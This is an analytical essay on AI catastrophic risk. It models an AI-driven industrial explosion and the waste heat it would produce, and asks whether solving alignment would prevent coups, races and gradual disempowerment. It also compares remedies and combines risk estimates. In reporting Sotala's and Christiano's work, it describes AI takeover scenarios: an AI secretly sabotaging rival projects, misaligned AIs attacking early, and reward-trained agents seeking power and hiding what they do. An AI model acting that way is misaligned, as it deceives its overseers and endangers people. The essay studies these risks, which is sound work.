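A production web could do great damage only if it grew large. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue in *The Industrial Explosion* that it could grow very quickly, and they expect three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and robot factories build more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this system could copy itself about once a year with today's physical technology. In the third stage, which is much more speculative, extremely small machines assemble structures in almost any form that physics allows.

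*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reaches a similar figure for robot factories by another method. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, assumes that AI can do all the work people do but that there is no other new technology. Today, the supply of workers limits how many factories are worth building. If factories could also make robot workers, their output could go into building more factories and more robots. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would cover its cost in six weeks.

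Binder uses US government tables that record what each industry buys from the others. The technical version of his argument, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, looks for the fastest growth rate *g* at which the whole economy can expand together:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here *x* lists the output of every industry. *Ax* is what production uses up, such as steel and electricity. *Dx* is what replaces worn-out equipment, and *gKx* is the new equipment needed for growth.

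An economy with a single product shows how this works. Suppose each dollar of output uses 50 cents of materials and wears out 10 cents of machinery, which leaves 40 cents for new machines. If 50 cents' worth of machines can produce a dollar of output a year, the new machines add 80% to capacity. At that rate, output doubles in about ten months.

The table shows how the doubling time changes as Binder adds more realistic costs.

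| What the calculation includes | Factories run day and night, with normal downtime | Every machine runs all the time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Plus the cost of robots and computing | 0.9 years | 0.6 years |
| Plus costlier mining and energy | 1.0 years | 0.6 years |
| Plus delays in construction and delivery | 1.2 years | 0.7 years |
| Plus people consuming part of the output | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

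The method has a good record in ordinary conditions. In 1945 its inventor, Wassily Leontief, projected US steel demand for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. But Binder is applying it to an economy unlike any that has existed, in which machinery would rise from about 1% of output to 17%, and construction from 5% to almost 20%.

Reaching that point would take time. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two years to double again. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that a wartime-style effort could double the output of established kinds of robot every 10 to 16 months. But new factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and more than two years in most Western countries.

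This growth doesn't require AI that keeps improving itself. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, while automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone. Recursive self-improvement matters mainly because it could let AI run the factories sooner and then improve the machines.

### When would waste heat become a problem?

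Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. DSHR's Blog (2026) explains that energy from fossil fuels or nuclear fusion adds new heat that the Earth has to radiate into space. The amount is small today, but it would grow with the economy even if industry produced no greenhouse gases.

World energy use is about 20 terawatts (TW), according to Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth*. To find how much sunlight the Earth absorbs, multiply the strength of sunlight (1,361 watts per square metre) by the area of the Earth's disc, then by 0.7, because the planet reflects about 30%:

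1,361 × π × (6,371,000 m)² × 0.7 ≈ 121,000 TW

One percent of this is 1,210 TW, about 60 times today's energy use. Energy use would reach that level after roughly six doublings (log₂ 60 ≈ 5.9).

Overcoming Bias' *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* says today's economy doubles about every 15 years. Energy use grows more slowly. Energy Central projects a tenfold increase in a century, which means doubling about every 30 years.

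| Time for energy use to double | Where the figure comes from | Years until waste heat equals 1% of absorbed sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | Current growth in energy use | 178 |
| 15 years | Current growth of the world economy | 89 |
| 2.2 years | Automated economy in which people consume part of the output | 13 |
| 1.2 years | Automated economy that reinvests everything | 7 |
| 1 year | Davidson and Hadshar's robot factories | 6 |
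| 9 months | Automated economy in which machines never stop | 4 |

The lower rows assume that an automated economy already produces as much as today's. If the first two doublings together took six years, as Binder expects for electricity, and the rest took one to two years each, waste heat would reach 1% after about 10 to 14 years.

Waste heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight would be about 2.4 watts per square metre, roughly 60% of the heating effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. On standard estimates of how the climate responds, it would eventually add a little under 2°C to any warming from greenhouse gases. About three more doublings of waste heat would bring it to 10% of absorbed sunlight, enough for about 7°C of warming even without feedbacks such as extra water vapour.

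Balbi and Lingam (2024) calculate in *Waste Heat and Habitability* that if energy use grows by about 1% a year, an Earth-like planet could become uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years. An economy whose energy use doubled every year would reach the same total growth in just over 14 years.

The example assumes that energy use grows as fast as output, so more efficient machines would delay the problem. Solar power would add less heat, because the ground would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway. But if panels produced an average of 40 watts per square metre, supplying 1,210 TW would take about 30 million square kilometres, an area the size of Africa. People would then lose land, one of the resources that runs short in Critch's story.

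### Do physical limits prevent the explosion?

Six or seven doublings of the economy would be enough to cause the damage, and thermodynamic limits don't rule them out. Technosphere's *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) argues that these limits tighten too quickly for AI to cause explosive economic growth. The limits do rule out yearly doublings for centuries, but that is much more growth than the damage requires. A limit that takes effect by making the planet too hot also gives people little protection.

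Limited raw materials would slow growth more than stop it. Binder finds that quadrupling the economy would use up most of the world's oil, but mining is only about 1% of output, so mining could become much more expensive without much effect on growth. Switching to solar power with batteries, or to nuclear power, would lengthen the doubling time to about a year and a half, not counting construction delays.

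Work that AI can't do might also hold growth back. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short, because everyone could move to the remaining tasks. That is more than four doublings, so growth could reach this limit fairly close to the point where waste heat matters.

Physical limits therefore allow serious harm but don't make it likely. A forum user who shared Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder commented that Binder's analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little information about how probable it is.

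### Would people let it happen?

Real companies often respond to competition less efficiently than the companies in Critch's scenario. Another LessWrong reviewer pointed out that large firms can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may turn against automation. This would slow the process and give governments more time, but it wouldn't necessarily change the outcome.

Law and property rights are stronger protections. A company can't take a farmer's water just because the company could use it more profitably. But it could offer a price few farmers would refuse, and thousands of separate sales could leave a region unable to feed itself. Nobody owns the atmosphere, so a company could add heat to it without buying anything. A company responsible for a thousandth of the world's waste heat would keep all the profit from its factories while other people suffered nearly all the warming.

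Governments have controlled problems of this kind before. Critch and Russell cite lead in food, which can do serious harm over time in amounts too small to notice. Regulators now test food and require shops to keep records. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, even though each could have profited by continuing to make them. Critch also cites Hunt's research on aviation, which found that competition can raise safety standards as well as lower them. But oil and tobacco companies delayed effective regulation for decades.

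Binder thinks regulation would slow an industrial explosion but doubts that it could prevent one. If one US state banned the robots, factories would move to another, and a country that allowed them would soon be far richer than one that didn't. If output doubled every year, a country with a two-year head start would have four times the production, and so more weapons. A similar incentive drives countries to race towards self-improving AI.

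But heavy industry is easier to watch than AI research, because a country can't hide thousands of square kilometres of factories and power stations. Governments could agree on a limit for each country's energy use and check compliance by satellite, long before waste heat reached 1%.

Even if they failed, humans would not automatically go extinct. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each step from a severe disaster to extinction needs its own evidence, because people live in many places and can adapt. Critch's story moves quickly from scarce resources to everyone's death, but a hotter world with less farmland could kill a great many people and still leave survivors.

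Competition also doesn't force countries to abandon their people as quickly as the story suggests. Suppose one country reinvests everything and grows at Binder's rate of 0.8 a year, while another spends 5% of its output on its citizens and grows at 0.76. The first would take about 17 years to become twice as large as the second. By then its economy would have grown about a million-fold, far beyond what the planet could withstand. Once an automated economy is large, looking after people takes only a small share of its output. Limiting the economy's total size would set a country back much more, because if it stopped growing, it would be half the size of its rival after about ten months.

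## Would solving alignment remove these dangers?

Solving alignment would remove the danger of AI acting against its operators. Most of the other dangers come from what operators want, or from competition between them. An AI that prevented coups and arms races would have to serve humanity as a whole, sometimes against its operators' wishes. Researchers disagree about whether anyone could build such an AI and whether it would arrive in time to help.

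### What does each side claim?

*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* predicts that even if developers align AI "to a given user and developer", people will keep handing it more power until it controls the future. The paper argues that humans would be unlikely to survive this for long. Coups and races could also happen with obedient AI.

Others argue that these problems would hardly matter if a superintelligence were misaligned, because everyone would lose control, including whoever owned the factories. They add that an aligned superintelligence could help with whatever problems remained, for example by designing vaccines or finding terms that rival governments would accept.

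The point about irrelevance is a good reason to work on misalignment first, but it doesn't show that people would be safe afterwards. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives another reason for urgency. By the time an AI takeover or an AI-enabled coup is an obvious danger, it may be too late to respond, and powerful AIs or people will be pushing to make it happen. But this argument applies equally to coups and takeovers, and an AI that obeys its operator prevents only takeovers.

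### Aligned with whom?

An AI is aligned in the usual sense, here called operator alignment, if it does what its developers or users intend. An AI aligned with humanity would instead act in the interests of people in general, even when its operator wanted something else.

Solving operator alignment would not determine what operators ask AI to do. *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards* argues that any method that could point AI at the flourishing of all intelligent life could also point it at anything else, so some person or group will have to choose the goal.

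Aligning AI with its operators also does little for people who don't operate anything important. In the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one reader objected that shareholders could still direct their wealth as they do now, so something else would have to go wrong before *everyone* lost out. The reader specified "everyone" because people without much capital could lose out even if nothing else went wrong.

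Alignment with humanity would remove much more of the danger. An AI aligned this way would refuse to help with a coup or design a pathogen. If rival governments both relied on it, it would have no reason to help one of them strike first. It would also treat lost farmland and a hotter climate as harms, even if they cost the factory's owner nothing.

Gradual disempowerment is harder to classify, because people who agree on all the facts could still disagree about whether it is a disaster. Suppose this AI makes every important decision well, while people live comfortably but have no say. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, because people are selfish and often incompetent. Sienicki and Sienicki, by contrast, count a permanent loss of influence as an existential outcome even if people survive and prosper.

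Building an AI aligned with humanity raises problems that aligning it with its operator avoids. People disagree about what is good for humanity, so someone would have to settle the question or design a fair way to settle it. If the designers got it wrong, an AI that overrides its operator for humanity's sake might also override the people trying to correct it. One such AI also wouldn't be enough, because if 19 of the 20 most capable systems refused to design a pathogen, an attacker could still use the other one.

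Much of the dispute therefore comes from using "alignment" to mean two different things. Operator alignment, which most developers are working on, does little to prevent coups and races. The hope that alignment would solve everything else depends on AI being wise and impartial as well as obedient, or on operators being willing to take good advice.

### Would the help arrive in time?

Even a wise and impartial superintelligence can't prevent a disaster that happens before anyone builds it. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), a summary of his longer work, Kaj Sotala argues that disaster might come first because an AI needs only a few "crucial capabilities", such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation, to be dangerous, even if it isn't superhuman at everything.

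Sotala also distinguishes an AI with a decisive strategic advantage, which could dominate the world completely, from one with a *major* strategic advantage, which could do catastrophic damage. He defines catastrophic damage as serious global harm with at least ten million deaths. He was writing mainly about AI that turns against people, but an obedient AI with the same capabilities would give its operator the same advantage.

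Operator alignment would prevent the harm in one of his example scenarios but might not in another. In one, several misaligned AIs each fear that a more capable AI will act first, so they attack early despite poor odds and do enormous damage before people contain them. In the other, Google follows a strategy AI's advice, takes increasingly questionable steps to gain power and becomes the dominant force in the world, while the AI secretly sabotages rival projects. Google could still have become dominant if the AI had been faithfully carrying out the wishes of the company's executives.

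Apparent success at alignment could even lead people to remove other safeguards. Sotala lists reasons people might deliberately set an AI free, including competition, ethical beliefs, desperation and confidence in the AI's values. A company that believed it had solved alignment would have that confidence even if it was wrong.

How much an aligned AI could help also depends on whether defence can keep up with attack. In the comments on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, one reader doubts that, in most fields, attackers have so large an advantage that whoever moves first essentially wins. The reader thinks biotechnology comes closest to this, so an aligned AI may help least there.

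### Which remedies help with which dangers?

Chin modelled the steps from cause to harm for six kinds of AI risk and found that the useful places to intervene differ. For a sudden loss of control, most precautions belong early, such as stopping development when models approach dangerous levels of automated research. Early action is much harder for a gradual loss of control, because the cause is AI that is good at many tasks, which people want. The remedies for it concern how society adopts AI and whether people who lose work can still meet their needs. For war, the remedies concern relations between countries more than AI itself.

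The table compares five remedies. The ratings are judgements about how each danger works, since nobody has measured these effects. "Limits on control" means rules about who may run or change the most capable systems.

| Danger | Alignment research | Outside visibility into AI companies | Slower scale-up | Defences built in advance | Limits on control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned takeover | Helps most | Helps | Helps | Helps a little | Helps |
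| Faults passed to successors | Helps with known faults | Helps | Helps | Little effect | May worsen: fewer people check |
| Defences outrun | Helps if AI refuses attackers | May worsen: secrets can leak | Helps | Helps most | Helps |
| Seizure of power | May worsen: AI obeys plotters | Helps | May worsen: powers to slow AI can favour one group | May worsen: surveillance | Helps if several bodies share control, worsens if one has it |
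| Races and war | May worsen: starting looks safer | Helps | Helps if rivals slow too | May worsen: looks like a bid for dominance | May worsen: excluded rivals feel threatened |
| Gradual disempowerment | Little effect | Helps a little | Helps | Helps if laws come early | Helps if many people share control |
| Unsteered growth | Little effect | Little effect | Helps | Helps if limits come early | Little effect |

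The sharpest conflict is over secrecy, which makes a company's best model harder for criminals to steal or copy but also hides the company's conduct. In six of the interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers cited security or stopping capabilities from spreading as a reason for companies to keep such models internal. One participant called internal-only use a "big risk factor, because there's just less information". Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring some tests of automated research to be run on isolated networks, so that neither the AI nor sensitive results can get out. Auditors inside the company could then see what was happening without taking the model elsewhere.

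Building defences can also conflict with slowing down. In *An Alien Mind* (September 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper, says the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other AI. He adds that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026). His argument is stronger for cybersecurity than for defences such as mask stockpiles or new laws, because smarter models leave less time to prepare those.

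Rules for slowing AI progress are also hard to specify. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how far AI capabilities may increase within a given period. But a researcher told Field and colleagues that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it matches the danger it stands for. A limit on a benchmark score is easy to check but also easy to evade. A ban on "autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger better, but officials would have to decide what counts, and a government could abuse that discretion to favour one company.

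### What happens when the risks are combined?

The paperclip argument depends on all five of its premises, so it is less likely to be right than any one of them. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the argument would have a 33% chance of being right. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls this a conjunctive risk. In a disjunctive risk, any of several conditions would be enough, so disaster is at least as likely as the most likely condition. AI risk as a whole combines the two, because there are several routes to disaster and each has its own requirements.

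An example with invented probabilities shows what this means for alignment. Suppose the chances of disaster over some period are:

- 5% from misaligned AI, including faults passed to successors
- 4% from attacks that outrun defences
- 3% from a seizure of power
- 3% from war
- 3% from gradual disempowerment
- 2% from unsteered growth

If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

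1 − (0.95 × 0.96 × 0.97³ × 0.98) ≈ 18.4%

Eliminating misalignment reduces this to 14.1%. That is a larger reduction than eliminating any other single route would achieve, but more than three-quarters of the risk remains.

The risks are unlikely to be independent, because very fast AI progress would make most of them worse. Suppose there is a 25% chance of rapid acceleration, and each disaster is nine times as likely with it as without it. If the average risks stay the same, the chance of a seizure of power, for example, is 9% with acceleration and 1% without. The chance of at least one disaster is then 47% with acceleration and 6.5% without, or 16.6% overall. This is slightly lower than if the risks were independent, because the disasters are more likely to happen together. The chance of two or more therefore doubles, from 1.5% to 3%.

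The next table starts from this linked version and changes one assumption at a time.

| What changes | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.6% |
| Alignment solved, with no effect on other risks | 13.1% |
| Alignment solved, and good advice from AI halves every other risk | 7.0% |
| Alignment solved, but obedient AI doubles the risk of a seizure of power | 15.4% |
| Alignment solved, but obedient AI triples that risk | 17.6% |
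| Rapid acceleration prevented | 6.5% |
| Rapid acceleration prevented, but the powers used to do so raise the risk of a seizure of power from 1% to 8% | 13.1% |

The value of solving alignment depends mostly on how it changes the other risks. If aligned AI gives good advice and people follow it, solving alignment removes more than half of the total risk. But people could end up in slightly more danger than before if the AI obeys people who would misuse it.

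Preventing acceleration looks very effective here only because the example assumes that speed makes every disaster nine times as likely. Sienicki and Sienicki call self-improvement a possible "risk amplifier", but say it could also improve safety testing and defences, so nobody can assume its overall effect. Neither they nor Chin gives probabilities for the routes.

People who put alignment first could fairly object to the 5%. Someone who shared Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism might say that misaligned AI had a 90% chance of causing disaster. Solving alignment would then cut the total risk, treating the dangers as independent, from 91% to 14%, and most other work would seem a distraction by comparison.

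They could also object that the example treats all disasters as equally bad. Sienicki and Sienicki separate the chance of a catastrophe from the chance that people never recover, and they leave room for permanent loss without any catastrophe, as in gradual disempowerment:

P(permanent loss) = P(catastrophe) × P(no recovery after it) + P(permanent loss without a catastrophe)

If a misaligned takeover were irreversible but half of the other disasters were temporary, the chance of permanent loss in the independent version would be 11.9%. Solving alignment would cut it to 7.3%, removing almost two-fifths of the risk instead of less than a quarter.

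### What do AI researchers believe?

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people in 2025, and 20 of them called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 transcripts, researchers described it as amplifying other risks, and one said, "It just speeds up other threat models."

In 17 transcripts, researchers feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Researchers raised concentration of power as a concern about automated research in only six transcripts, although the paper's abstract lists it among the most frequent concerns. In another six, they mentioned people losing their jobs or relevance, and in three they mentioned commercial pressure to neglect safety. Only two researchers clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but in 16 transcripts researchers doubted explosive growth on technical grounds.

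These counts show what came up in conversation and don't rank the dangers. The interviewers didn't ask whether solving alignment would remove the other dangers. Only one researcher sorted the answers into themes, so nobody checked whether a second person would have counted them the same way. Still, the view that self-improvement speeds up many dangers at once was much more common in this group than a focus on any single danger other than misalignment.

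Paul Christiano, who described the slow failure in *What failure looks like* and led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, has since become more worried about losing control of AI. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported in September that he was joining the board of the company's nonprofit foundation. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026) warned of a meaningful risk that rapid acceleration would lead to "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, which implies about 6% in each of the second and third years. He described these numbers as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model.

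Christiano thinks AI could fully automate AI research within several months to several years. In the six months after that, he says, algorithms could improve more than they have since the transformer was invented nearly a decade ago. He also worries that companies train AI agents to maximize reward, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. He says recent incidents suggest that this danger is more than theoretical.

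Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) contrasts this warning with Christiano's long-standing belief that AI would take off fairly gradually and people would make it safe. His view has changed less than this contrast suggests, and mostly in how soon he thinks the danger could arrive. He had already written that the slow phase might look brief from outside, and a commenter on his statement quotes an older post in which he was "extremely unhappy" with a significant risk of trouble.

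His warning supports the view that misalignment is urgent, but he doesn't expect alignment research to be enough. He wants companies to slow down when necessary, share evidence about risk and work towards common standards. He believes that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take coordination within and between countries.

Christiano's new role shows how hard it is to design a safeguard that covers the danger. He will serve on the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board. A commenter quotes an agreement with California's attorney general that lets the committee stop OpenAI from releasing a model. Another commenter objected that most of the extinction risk comes from training and internal use, and a company can automate its research without releasing anything.
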